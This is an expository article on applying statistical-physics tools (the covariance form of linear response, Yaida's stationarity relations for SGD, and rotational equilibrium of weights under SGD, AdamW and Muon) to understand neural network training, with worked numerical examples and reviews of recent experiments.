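# Linear response and fluctuation theory as tools for understanding neural network training

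## Response, fluctuation and temperature in physics and in training

Linear response theory, a branch of statistical physics, relates how much a system's properties change under a small push to how much they fluctuate without one. This lets physicists predict the effect of a push from the fluctuations alone. Machine learning researchers have applied the theory, along with its notions of temperature and equilibrium, to the training of neural networks. In training, the push might be a change in the data, and the fluctuations are those of the network's weights.

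The oldest example is Einstein's account of a pollen grain in water. Water molecules strike the grain from all sides and make it jitter, and the same molecules slow it when a force pulls it. Einstein's relation, μ = D/(k_B T), connects the two effects. Here μ, the mobility, is the grain's drift speed per unit of force, D measures how fast the undisturbed grain wanders, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Measuring D at a known temperature therefore lets us predict how fast the grain will drift under a given force. Marini Bettolo Marconi, Puglisi and colleagues (2008), in *Fluctuation-Dissipation*, trace the development from this result through the work of Nyquist and Onsager to Ryogo Kubo's general theory.

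### Training as a noisy descent

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. The loss is the average error over a set of examples. For a language model, the error on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next word. Training moves the weights downhill on the loss. Computing the slope, or gradient, over the whole training set at every step would cost too much, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a small random batch of examples, a mini-batch, and takes the step

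w ← w − η∇L_B(w),

where w stands for all the weights, L_B is the loss on the mini-batch and η is the learning rate. Averaged over the choice of mini-batch, the step follows the gradient on the whole training set. The random difference on any one draw is the gradient noise, and its covariance shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the batch size.

Because of this noise, the weights keep wandering after the loss levels off, much as the pollen grain does. *Fluctuation-Dissipation Relations for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yaida, 2018) uses Brownian motion as the model for this comparison. As in physics, one follows an observable rather than each weight. An observable is any number computable from the weights, such as the loss on a chosen set of examples.

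### The posterior as a Boltzmann distribution

Physicists use the Boltzmann distribution to describe a system at a fixed temperature. A configuration w with energy H(w) has probability proportional to exp(−βH(w)), where β is the inverse temperature. All configurations are about equally likely when β is small (hot), and the probability concentrates on the configurations with the lowest energy as β becomes large (cold).

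Bayesian statistics reaches the same form from another direction. It starts with a prior π(w), a distribution over weights fixed before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the data. If the loss L is an average negative log-probability, then the probability of n examples together is exp(−nL(w)). The result, with an extra factor β for generality, is the posterior:

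p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w)) π(w).

Setting β = 1 gives Bayes' theorem, and other values temper the posterior by raising the probability of the data to the power β. If we treat the loss as an energy and nβ as the inverse temperature, the posterior is a Boltzmann distribution, with the prior as a fixed weighting of the configurations. Increasing the amount of data, n, therefore lowers the temperature. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) completes the analogy by matching a shift in the training data to an external field.

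The match is one of mathematical form and does not imply that training draws a network's weights from the posterior. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Elliott and Murfet define their quantities with the population loss, the average over the whole data distribution, for which the theory is cleaner. That loss cannot be computed, so they estimate the quantities with the empirical loss, the average over the n examples at hand.

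### Why a response equals a covariance

A magnet can be modelled as many atomic spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). One observable is the magnetization M, the sum of the spins. A magnetic field of strength h changes the energy from H to H − hM, which favours configurations with more spins up. The response is the resulting change in the average of M, and the susceptibility is the response per unit of field in the limit of a weak field.

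The same definitions work for any observable φ and any perturbation F. Let the energy become H − hF, and write ⟨φ⟩ₕ for the average of φ in the perturbed system. Then:

⟨φ⟩ₕ = ∫ φ exp(−β(H − hF)) dw / ∫ exp(−β(H − hF)) dw

∂⟨φ⟩ₕ/∂h = β⟨φF⟩ₕ − β⟨φ⟩ₕ⟨F⟩ₕ

at h = 0: χ = β(⟨φF⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨F⟩) = β Cov[φ, F]

Differentiating the numerator brings down a factor βF, and differentiating the denominator subtracts the product of the two averages. The result is a covariance, which is positive when φ and F tend to be high together. This covariance identity expresses the response to a push using only averages in the unperturbed system.

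*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) illustrates the link between response and fluctuation with a cloud of samples from the distribution. The perturbation gives some samples more weight and others less, without moving any of them. If the samples that gain weight don't tend to have high or low φ, the average of φ doesn't change.

We can check the covariance identity on a single spin with values ±1, taking β = 1 and Boltzmann weights of 2 for up and ½ for down. The spin is up with probability 0.8, so its average is 0.6 and its variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. With φ and F both equal to the spin, the identity gives a susceptibility of 0.64. A field h multiplies the two weights by exp(h) and exp(−h), which determines the exact change in the average spin.

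| Field h | Predicted change in the average | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0064 | 0.00636 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.0602 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.335 |

The prediction is off by less than 1% at h = 0.01 and by about 6% at h = 0.1. At h = 1 it would put the average at 1.24, above the maximum possible value of 1. The identity gives the exact slope at h = 0, and the error comes from extrapolating too far along it. The linear regime is the range in which the slope still predicts the response well, and its width for a real network can only be found by measurement. A spin that fluctuates less also responds less. If this one were up 99% of the time, its variance would be about 0.04 and it would respond to a weak field about one sixteenth as strongly.

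Covariances of this sort can reveal structure that nobody observed directly. Elliott and Murfet simulated a 20-by-20 grid of interacting spins, divided down the middle by a wall with a one-site gap. Without applying a field, they drew 20,000 samples at each temperature and computed the covariance of one probe spin on the left with the total magnetization of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the probe's own half was more than 25 times the covariance with the other half, so the fluctuations alone were enough to detect the wall. Near the critical temperature, where correlations stretch across the whole grid, the ratio fell towards 1.

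For a network, the push is usually a change of data. Mixing a small fraction h of new data into the training distribution changes the loss to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. This is the same perturbation with F = −ΔL and inverse temperature nβ, so the average of φ changes at the rate −nβ Cov[φ, ΔL]. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, divide by nβ and define the susceptibility as −Cov[φ, ΔL]. For example, φ could be the loss on a test question, and the new data could be one extra copy of a training example. If the weights in the posterior that do badly on the example also tend to do badly on the question, the covariance is positive, and giving the example more weight lowers the loss on the question. The result stays exact when the posterior comes from a finite dataset and the push is a change in the weight of one example.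 Bayesian statisticians had also found this form of the result, as a measure of how much a conclusion depends on a single case.

### Three results under one name

Elliott and Murfet call the covariance identity the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. Wang and colleagues call it the static fluctuation–response relation and describe the first name as loose usage. Their objection is reasonable, because two other results go by nearly the same name and rest on different assumptions.

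The covariance identity requires little more than a distribution of Boltzmann form. It does not involve time, and it holds whether the samples come from a physical system or a computer's random number generator, provided they follow the distribution.

Yaida's stationarity relations, by contrast, describe SGD itself, with its finite steps and whatever noise the mini-batches produce. Once the distribution of the weights has stopped changing, any observable must have the same average before and after a step, so each choice of observable gives an equation between averages. These equations don't require a Boltzmann distribution, Gaussian noise or a bowl-shaped loss, but they also don't predict the effect of changing the dataset. They assume only that the weights have reached a stationary distribution, and one may not exist. With the usual classification loss and no penalty on large weights, for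 example, the weights can grow without limit.

The fluctuation-dissipation theorem proper is about time. Let C(t, t′) be the correlation between a quantity A at time t and the same quantity at an earlier time t′, and let R(t, t′) be the change in A at time t after a brief kick at t′. In units where k_B = 1, the theorem is

R(t, t′) = (1/T) ∂C(t, t′)/∂t′.

The derivation by Marini Bettolo Marconi and colleagues requires two terms to cancel, which they do because correlations in thermal equilibrium are the same whether the process runs forwards or backwards. If the push stays on long enough for the system to settle, the accumulated response is the variance of A divided by T, which is the covariance identity again.

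The difference between a stationary state and thermal equilibrium is therefore crucial. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026) illustrates it with a beaker in which a substance R turns into P and back. When the beaker is closed and in equilibrium, the two reactions run at equal rates and the ratio of R to P stays constant. If we continuously add R and remove P, the ratio again settles to a constant. This state is also stationary, but it is not in equilibrium, because material keeps flowing through the reaction and a film of the individual reactions would look different in reverse.

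The distribution of weights can stay constant while probability circulates within it. The *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning give conditions that rule out such a current. The noise must have the same strength everywhere and in every direction, and the force must be the negative gradient of some energy. Langevin motion with added white noise meets these conditions, and its stationary distribution is then the Boltzmann distribution. SGD generally does not meet them. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) point out that gradient noise differs between directions and changes with the weights, so the dynamics need not have an equilibrium description. Yaida's equations can then hold exactly even when the time-dependent fluctuation-dissipation theorem fails.

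### Weights that SGD visits and weights drawn from a posterior

If SGD keeps running after the loss has levelled off, the weights recorded at each step form a random collection of networks. Draws from the posterior form another. The networks in both collections have low loss, but different factors determine how widely each collection is spread.

In a quadratic bowl, the posterior and SGD can distribute the average loss differently across directions. Under the posterior, with a prior flat enough to ignore, each direction contributes 1/(2nβ), whatever its curvature. Under SGD, Yaida's relations give a contribution of η/4 times the mean square of the mini-batch gradient along that direction. With a learning rate η of 0.01 and mean squares of 4 and 1 in two directions, the contributions are 0.01 and 0.0025, and no single value of nβ reproduces both. An effective temperature, a number set by learning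 rate and batch size that stands in for T, can therefore match the overall spread of the SGD iterates and still get the shape of their distribution wrong.

Researchers disagree about how far apart the two collections are in real networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) judge that training probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. They argue that SGD would need unrealistically long to explore the landscape, and that even within one low-loss region it does not visit points with the density the posterior assigns. They find it more plausible that the volumes of whole regions determine how often training ends up in each. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) are more favourable to the Bayesian claim. They argue that, with reasonable settings, the local steady state of SGD is effectively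 a tempered posterior, corrected for which places SGD can reach. The two positions are closer than they look, because a posterior that needs tempering and this correction is no longer the one in Bayes' theorem.

A covariance measured over posterior samples predicts how a posterior average would move if the data changed. A network retrained by SGD on the changed data may not move the same way, and checking this requires retraining a network. Similarly, fluctuations measured along an SGD run may not reflect posterior uncertainty.

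Most work on trained networks uses a narrower posterior, because sampling the full one is intractable and the aim is to study one particular network. Baker and colleagues replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w₀. The resulting localized posterior is proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w₀|²), where Lₙ is the empirical loss and γ sets how strongly the samples stay near w₀. They sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds a pull towards w₀ and artificial noise to SGD. The update is w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w₀)] + ξ, where L_B is the mini-batch loss, ε is the step size and ξ is Gaussian noise of variance ε. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* attributes the difference from plain SGD entirely to the noise, which is independent and Gaussian in Langevin sampling but structured in mini-batch SGD.

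The accuracy of the samples depends on the sampler. The scheme in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) leaves out the accept-or-reject step that would correct for finite step size, as does SGLD as people run it on networks. The sampler's settings also determine which distribution it samples. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that Langevin training of a two-layer network at temperature T with weight decay γ (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) samples a posterior whose prior has variance T/γ, so changing the temperature alone also changes the prior. For a transformer with 3 million parameters, Baker and colleagues chose nβ = 30, γ = 300 and 200 draws from each of four chains. An untempered posterior over a million examples would have nβ equal to a million, so their distribution is at a far higher temperature, and the pull towards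 w₀ keeps the samples near that point.

In Elliott and Murfet's simulation of a grid of spins, the sampler got stuck in one of the two aligned states below the critical temperature. The measured covariances dropped sharply, even though the covariances of the full Boltzmann distribution, which includes both states, are large. With a localized posterior, the restriction to one region is deliberate. Its covariances describe the neighbourhood of one trained network, not solutions that a fresh training run might find elsewhere.

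### By construction, by fitting or by prediction

When a formula from physics agrees with a measurement on a network, the agreement may be strong evidence that the formula applies or almost no evidence, depending on how it came about.

Some relations, such as the covariance identity, are true by construction. This identity holds for every Boltzmann-type distribution, so confirming it with posterior samples tests the sampler and the code but provides no evidence about learning. A failed check can still be useful. For example, when Yaida's relations fail, training has not yet reached a stationary state.

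Other agreements come from fitting a free parameter after the measurement. *Introduction to dynamical mean-field theory of randomly connected neural networks* (2023) reports straight-line fits of response against correlation in linear random networks, which gave effective temperatures of 0.514 for symmetric connections, 0.531 for uncorrelated ones and 0.541 for antisymmetric ones. The fits gave a temperature for all three networks, although the equilibrium theorem covers only the symmetric one. A fitted temperature becomes informative when it also predicts a measurement that was not used in the fit.

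The remaining class, which is more demanding, consists of predictions fixed in advance and then checked by an experiment that could have contradicted them. Wang and colleagues computed covariances on a reward model (a network that scores another model's answers), used them to reweight the training examples, and retrained to see whether the bias they were targeting had shrunk. Even here, the theory gave only the direction of the reweighting. The experimenter tunes the strength, as Elliott and Murfet say of the method in general.

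Model size matters in each case because a relation that holds in a two-layer network may fail in a large one, where the linear regime can be narrower and the sampler has a far larger parameter space to explore and may miss parts of it. Baker and colleagues worked with 3 million parameters, while the reward model had 9 billion.

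## Relations that hold once stochastic gradient descent has settled

Yaida's stationarity relations connect quantities measurable during a run of stochastic gradient descent, and they assume only that the distribution of the weights has stopped changing. For networks with normalization layers, one of these relations gives the size at which the weights settle and the speed at which they keep rotating. Developers of large language models now use that result.

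### Deriving the relations

Written out for an observable O, the condition that a step of SGD leaves its average unchanged is

⟨O(w)⟩ = ⟨O(w − η∇L_B(w))⟩.

The average on the right is over the weights and the choice of mini-batch, which must be independent of the current weights. Yaida calls this relation the master equation. The other relations follow from choosing an observable and expanding the equation.

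If O is the weight vector itself, the equation gives ⟨∇L⟩ = 0: the gradient of the full loss has no preferred direction on average. The squared length of the weights is more informative. One step changes it to

|w − η∇L_B|² = |w|² − 2η w·∇L_B + η²|∇L_B|².

Its average must stay the same, so the last two terms cancel on average:

⟨w·∇L⟩ = (η/2)⟨|∇L_B|²⟩.

Yaida writes the right-hand side as (η/2)⟨Tr C̃⟩, where C̃ is the matrix of averaged products of mini-batch gradient components and its trace is the mean squared length of the mini-batch gradient. Yaida numbers this the first relation, but "norm relation" is more descriptive, since the inward pull of the loss balances the outward spread from finite, noisy steps. With momentum, each step follows a decaying sum v of past gradients, and the right-hand side becomes (η/2)(1 + μ)⟨|v|²⟩, where μ is the momentum coefficient.

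Yaida's second relation takes the loss as the observable. Expanding L(w − η∇L_B) in powers of η gives

⟨|∇L|²⟩ = (η/2)⟨Tr(HC̃)⟩ + terms of order η²,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The left-hand side contains the gradient on the whole training set, which costs more to compute than a mini-batch gradient. In return, its slope against η gives the curvature of the loss, averaged over the directions in which the gradients are largest. If the plot bends at small η, the loss is not a simple bowl over the region that SGD visits, or the noise changes from place to place.

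### What the derivation leaves out

These steps require no particular shape for the noise or the loss, and the loss need not be convex. The norm relation contains only the mean square of the mini-batch gradient, because squaring a step produces no higher-order terms. The curvature relation also contains higher moments of the noise, but these appear as explicit terms, so they don't have to be neglected.

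The derivation also keeps SGD's steps discrete. Many physics-inspired treatments instead model SGD as a stochastic differential equation in continuous time, and Yaida argues that no limit justifies this. In such an equation, random kicks over a short time dt must scale with √dt. The obvious choice is to let dt be the learning rate η, but SGD multiplies the noise by η rather than √η, so the noise disappears as η goes to zero, leaving an ordinary differential equation. Keeping the noise in effect means sending one factor of η to zero while holding another finite. The approximation can still work well when η times the curvature is small, and the size of the error is easy to see in one dimension.

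The loss L = w²/2 has curvature 1. If each mini-batch gradient is w + ξ, where ξ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, a step gives w ← (1 − η)w − ηξ. The stationary variance V of w then satisfies V = (1 − η)²V + η², so V = η/(2 − η). At η = 0.1, V is 0.0526 and the mean loss above the minimum is half of that, 0.0263. The norm relation gives the same V, since the mean squared mini-batch gradient is V + 1 = 1.0526, and multiplying it by η/2 gives 0.0526. The continuous-time formula omits V from the mean squared gradient, which gives an excess loss of η/4 = 0.025.

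| Learning rate η | Exact mean excess loss | Small-step formula η/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0263 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 9.5 | 0.475 |

The iterates diverge when η > 2, which the small-step formula does not predict. The case η = 1 also shows that the norm relation does not require Gaussian noise. Suppose ξ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each step then sends w to −ξ, so the stationary distribution is two spikes at +1 and −1, which is far from Gaussian. Its variance is 1, the mean squared mini-batch gradient is 2, and the norm relation holds exactly.

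### Two small networks

Yaida measured both relations in two networks trained on real data. The first was a multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers) with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained to classify the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. The second was a small convolutional network, trained with momentum of 0.9 on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Both used batches of 100 and a weight decay of 0.01.

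Yaida first ran each network for 100 passes through the data at η = 0.1, then lowered the learning rate in stages to 0.003 for the perceptron and 0.0001 for the convolutional network. The running averages of the two sides of the norm relation converged to each other at every rate Yaida plotted, but more slowly at lower rates. The variance in the one-dimensional bowl also settles more slowly at lower rates, taking roughly 1/(2η) steps.

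The convergence is weak evidence that physics describes learning. For plain SGD, expanding the squared length shows that w·∇L_B − (η/2)|∇L_B|² equals the drop in |w|² over that step, divided by 2η. Over a long run, these drops add up to the total drop in |w|², so the averages of w·∇L_B and (η/2)|∇L_B|² must meet once the length of the weight vector levels off, whatever the rest of the network is doing. The measurement is therefore a good check on whether the norm has stopped drifting.

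The curvature relation was more informative. For the perceptron, the mean squared full gradient grew in proportion to η up to about 0.01, as expected for a quadratic loss with constant noise. For the convolutional network, the plot was visibly curved even near η = 0.001. This is a problem for theories that use a quadratic approximation to the loss around a trained network, because people often train such networks at far higher learning rates. Yaida used the relation to infer the shape of the loss and did not compare the slope with a separately computed Hessian, so the experiment doesn't test the relation itself.

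Yaida also turned the norm relation into an automatic learning-rate schedule. At the end of each pass through the data, the rule compares the two running averages. If they agree to within 1%, it lowers the learning rate by 10% and restarts the averages. With momentum-free SGD on both networks, the rule eventually matched the accuracy of a hand-made schedule that cut the rate tenfold every 100 passes, and beat AMSGrad, an adaptive optimizer, at its default settings. On CIFAR-10 it was slower than AMSGrad at first. Loosening the threshold to 10% and cutting the rate by 30% each time reduced some of this lag but lowered the final accuracy.

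### What a passed check leaves open

A settled run must satisfy the norm relation, but satisfying it doesn't prove that a run has settled. The relation involves only one number, and the network's function can keep changing while |w|² stays constant. A stationary state can also depend on the run's history. At small learning rates, Yaida expects SGD to have many separate stationary distributions around different minima, which merge as the rate rises. While they are separate, the averages describe only the distribution that the run is in.

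Without a penalty on their size, weights never settle under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower the loss by scaling up its weights. The squared norm |w|² grows only logarithmically with time, but Yaida included weight decay in both experiments to prevent this growth.

The relations also do not distinguish thermal equilibrium from a stationary state with a circulating current. For the product of two weights, the master equation constrains the sum ⟨w_i ∂_jL⟩ + ⟨w_j ∂_iL⟩, but a circulating current appears only in the difference between the two terms. Han, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Fluctuation-dissipation Type Theorem in Stochastic Linear Learning*, measured this difference for linear networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters. The largest entry of the difference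 was 12%, 9.6% and 4.5%, respectively, of the largest entry of the noise matrix. They judged the current insignificant but called the measure crude.

Han and colleagues also derived a matrix relation between the noise, the input correlations and the spread of the weights, and its two sides matched closely in shape, up to an overall constant. They could not reconcile this relation with Yaida's and suspected that several theorems of this type might exist. A simpler explanation is that their noise term includes the random variation in the correlation between inputs and outputs but omits the variation in the correlations among the inputs, whereas Yaida's includes the whole gradient.

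### When the scale of the weights doesn't matter

Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them to a standard size. Doubling all the weights that feed into such a layer therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss depends on the direction of the weight vector w but not on its length r = |w|. The gradient is perpendicular to w, because moving along w doesn't change the loss. Its magnitude is inversely proportional to r, because the same step turns a long vector through a smaller angle than a short one.

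Every step at right angles to w makes the vector slightly longer, by Pythagoras's theorem. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, makes it shorter. We can find where the two effects balance from the norm relation. Let G be the root-mean-square length of the mini-batch gradient when the weights have length 1, so that at length r it is G/r. Adding the penalty (λ/2)|w|² to the loss gives λr² on the left-hand side of the relation, since the rest of the gradient is perpendicular to w. Then

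λr² = (η/2)(G²/r² + λ²r²), and so r⁴ ≈ ηG²/(2λ).

The approximation drops a correction of relative size ηλ/2, which is tiny in practice, and treats r as nearly constant from step to step. The angle through which one step turns the weights is the length of the step, ηG/r, divided by r:

ηG/r² = √(2ηλ).

The gradient cancels out, so the angle through which the weights turn at each step depends only on the learning rate η and the weight decay λ, not on the data, the architecture or the current loss. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radian, just over half a degree. If successive turns are independent, the squares of their angles add, and the weights need about 10,000 steps to reach a substantially different direction.

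Unlike the rest of Yaida's theory, this result can hold before training has converged. It requires only that the length of the weights be roughly steady, which can happen while the loss is still falling. The function computed by such networks doesn't depend on the length of the weights, so penalizing length cannot make the function simpler. Weight decay acts mainly by setting how fast the weights change direction.

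### The ideal-gas description

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, rewrote this balance as a gas law. Weight decay corresponds to pressure, p = λ, and half the squared length of the weights to volume, V = r²/2. The temperature is T = √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1))), where d is the number of weights and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in each direction on the unit sphere. With R = (d − 1)/2, the formula for r becomes pV = RT. Stronger weight decay confines the weights to a smaller sphere, as pressure compresses a gas. The law is the formula for r in different notation, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues describe testing it as mainly a sanity check.

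They trained a narrow version of the image classifier ResNet-18, with 43,692 weights and a fully scale-invariant output, for a million steps at each of many settings of η and λ. The length of the weights followed the formula closely, except at large η and λ, where it exceeded the prediction. The theory uses a stochastic differential equation, which leaves out the full-batch gradient's contribution to the outward push. Yaida's discrete relation retains that contribution, because its C̃ contains the whole mini-batch gradient. The ideal gas also requires a constant noise level σ², but σ² changed with the hyperparameters, mostly with the product ηλ, so they had to measure it at each setting.

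Their more ambitious test concerned entropy, a measure of how widely the weights spread over the sphere. In thermodynamics, Maxwell relations connect changes in entropy to changes in more accessible quantities. Here the relation becomes

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (d − 1)/2.

They estimated S from the distances between 1,000 saved weight vectors, smoothed the estimates with a quadratic fit, and found that the two sides agreed to within about 3%.

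This test is less independent of the first than it seems. The entropy is the sum of a term for the directions of the weights and a term (d − 1) log r for the size of the sphere. Since r is proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), the size term alone contributes exactly (d − 1)/2 to the difference. The direction term cancels if it depends on η and λ only through their product. So the test confirms the formula for r again and adds only that learning rate and weight decay affect the spread of directions mainly through ηλ. Entropy estimates from 1,000 points in 43,692 dimensions are also biased, and the test relies on the bias being about the same at every setting.

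In a real network, the training loss cannot serve as the energy in the analogy. It could in a three-dimensional simulation with equally strong noise in all directions, where the results matched a Boltzmann distribution with the loss as its energy. In a real network, the noise is uneven, and the energy is an unknown function of both the loss and the noise. Sadrtdinov and colleagues therefore could not check on ResNet-18 whether SGD minimizes the free energy, the part of the theory that would have helped explain which solutions SGD tends to reach.

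### The same balance under AdamW

Few people train large models with plain SGD. For years the usual choice for language models was AdamW, which divides each component of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of its typical size and applies weight decay as a separate step. The size of an update then hardly depends on the size of the gradient. In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) worked out the balance for AdamW and several other optimizers by treating the updates as a random walk. They call the resulting steady turning rotational equilibrium.

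| Optimizer | Length of the weights at equilibrium | Rotation per step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (ηG²/2λ)^(1/4) | √(2ηλ) |
| SGD with momentum μ | (ηG²/(2λ(1 − μ)))^(1/4) | √(2ηλ/(1 + μ)) |
| AdamW with momentum β₁, C weights | √(ηC/2λ) | √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) |

At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, momentum makes the length of each AdamW step 0.23√(2ηλ) times the length of the weights. Momentum also makes successive steps point in similar directions, so the weights don't move through weight space more slowly. The contributions of one gradient to later steps still add up to √(2ηλ) times the length of the weights.

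Kosson and colleagues compared these formulas with the measured rotation of individual layers in ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photographs with momentum SGD, and in a version of the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2, trained with AdamW. The scale-invariant layers converged to the predicted rate, even though the formula contains no fitted quantity. They had added an extra normalization to the GPT-2 weights to make them exactly scale-invariant. In ordinary transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the weights are only approximately scale-invariant, but rotation was still often close to the predicted value.

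They then removed weight decay and instead rotated the weights at the predicted equilibrium rate, holding their length fixed. If weight decay works by controlling rotation, this should do equally well. On OpenWebText, GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.18 with either method, against 3.21 with neither. The exception was a small translation model, whose score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 34.6 to 20.0. Its original weight decay had been so weak that ordinary training never came near equilibrium, and the rotation rate predicted from it was far too slow. Light tuning raised the score to 34.7.

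Rotation may also explain why AdamW beats the older method of adding a weight penalty to Adam's loss. In the older method, the equilibrium rotation rate depends on the size of the gradient. Kosson and colleagues found that this rate differed by a factor of about 30 between layers of a ResNet-18, while under AdamW all layers rotated at similar rates. Forcing the layers to rotate at the same rate roughly closed the accuracy gap of about half a percentage point.

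*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) casts doubt on how general this is. In its experiment, a vision transformer was trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs with AdamW, and after every step the weights were rescaled to cancel the growth from the perpendicular part of the update. Almost nothing about training changed, although it should have changed a good deal if that growth were what balances weight decay.

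The likely reason is that some updates push the weights outward directly. Let u be the size of an update before the learning rate multiplies it, and c the cosine of the angle between the update and the weights, positive when it points outward. For small ηλ, the balance becomes

λr² = cur + ηu²/2.

*The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) derives two limits for the matrices that compute a transformer's attention queries. The random-walk result holds when the outward cosine c is well below √(2ηλ). When c is well above √(2ηλ), the length approaches cu/λ and the rotation falls to ηλ/c. For example, at ηλ = 0.0004 the random-walk rotation √(2ηλ) is 0.028, and an outward cosine of 0.1 would cut it to about 0.004, a seventh of that rate.

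Measurements on language models suggest that the outward push can be large, at least early in training. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) examines an AdamW run of the 70-million-parameter model Pythia and attributes 88% to 94% of the initial growth of the weights to alignment between updates and weights, and only a little to random spreading. The size of the weights then overshot its moving equilibrium value before weight decay brought it down. The random-walk formulas are therefore best treated as a limiting case that only some layers reach.

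### Weight norms in language-model pretraining

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, checked the predictions on language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. In one comparison they doubled the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.004 and halved the weight decay from 0.2 to 0.1. This doubled √(η/λ) but left ηλ unchanged, so the rotation rate should stay the same. The two loss curves nearly coincided, and the query and key matrices (two of the matrices in each attention layer) ended up about twice as long in the second run. This is good evidence for an equilibrium, but it doesn't show which kind. If an outward push with a steady cosine dominated, the length would be cu/λ and the rotation ηλ/c, so the same change of settings would also double the length and leave the rotation unchanged.

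The theory also explains why gradients often grow towards the end of training, when developers usually lower the learning rate η. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, derived the steady ratio of gradient size to weight size for SGD, √(2λ/η), and an approximate counterpart for AdamW. Cutting η tenfold raises the SGD ratio by a factor of about 3.2. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run of Wen and colleagues, the query, key and value matrices shrank and their gradients grew as the learning rate fell.

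Since 2025 many developers have moved from AdamW to Muon, an optimizer that replaces the averaged gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values are all about 1. Its updates therefore have a nearly fixed size, and a similar balance applies. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, followed the weights of a 932-million-parameter language model through 376,000 steps of Muon while the learning rate η fell to a tenth of its peak. The typical size of the weights dropped by roughly 60% from its maximum. A pure random walk, with length proportional to √η, would give a drop of 68%.

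Apte's own formula includes the outward push and tracks the observed size of the weights well until about step 300,000. It takes the measured alignment and update size as inputs, so its success shows that the weights stay close to a moving balance point, but not that the curve can be predicted from the settings alone. Near the end, the balance point moved faster than the weights could follow, because they adjust over about 1/(2ηλ) steps, which in this run was around 1,000 at the peak learning rate and 10,000 at the final one.

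Apte proposed making the decay per step proportional to η² instead of η. For a random walk, the squared length of the weights at equilibrium is the squared step size divided by twice the decay per step. The squared step size and the decay now both scale as η², so the length no longer depends on the learning rate. In the experiment, the length stayed nearly constant, and the weights at the end of training were 5.4 times as large as under ordinary decay. The model matched the ordinary run's best loss in about 30% fewer steps. Part of the gain may come from a change in how fast the weights rotate during training, because cutting the learning rate tenfold now slows rotation tenfold, compared with a factor of 3.2 under ordinary decay.

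Thinking Machines Lab used this rule to train Inkling, a leading open language model with 975 billion parameters, released in July 2026. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the developers trained the large matrices with Muon and tied weight decay to the square of the learning rate. Apte cites the developers' report that this kept the overall size of the weights stable across training runs of different lengths.

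Wen and colleagues dispensed with the equilibrium. Their method, Hyperball, resets each weight matrix to its initial norm after every step and fixes the relative size of the update, so the learning rate sets the rotation directly. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% more data-efficient than AdamW, while Muon with ordinary weight decay was about 10% more data-efficient. The best learning rate also transferred better from small models to large ones. Across networks of 4 to 512 layers, it varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay. At 8 billion parameters, Hyperball's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the experimenters picked the settings for both runs by hand.

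Controlling the weights' length matters most in long runs, because without weight decay the weights keep growing and each step turns them less. *MuonGS* (2026) proves lower bounds on the total relative movement under Muon. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps without decay, but in proportion to the number of steps with decay or a fixed length.

*Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that rotation is what matters. Applying weight decay only early in training left the weights smaller afterwards, so later steps were larger relative to them, and the final loss was 0.017 lower than without decay. The experimenters then replayed the two trajectories in models of 162 million parameters with a fixed weight length and no decay. The early-decay trajectory again reached a lower loss in all three replays, by 0.022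 to 0.023. The benefit persisted when the weights had the same length, as expected if length matters only through the relative step size.

Yaida's adaptive schedule has not been as widely adopted in language-model training. Most of the open pretraining recipes that Apte surveyed set the learning-rate schedule in advance, with the rate falling along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, rather than lowering the rate once some quantity becomes stationary.

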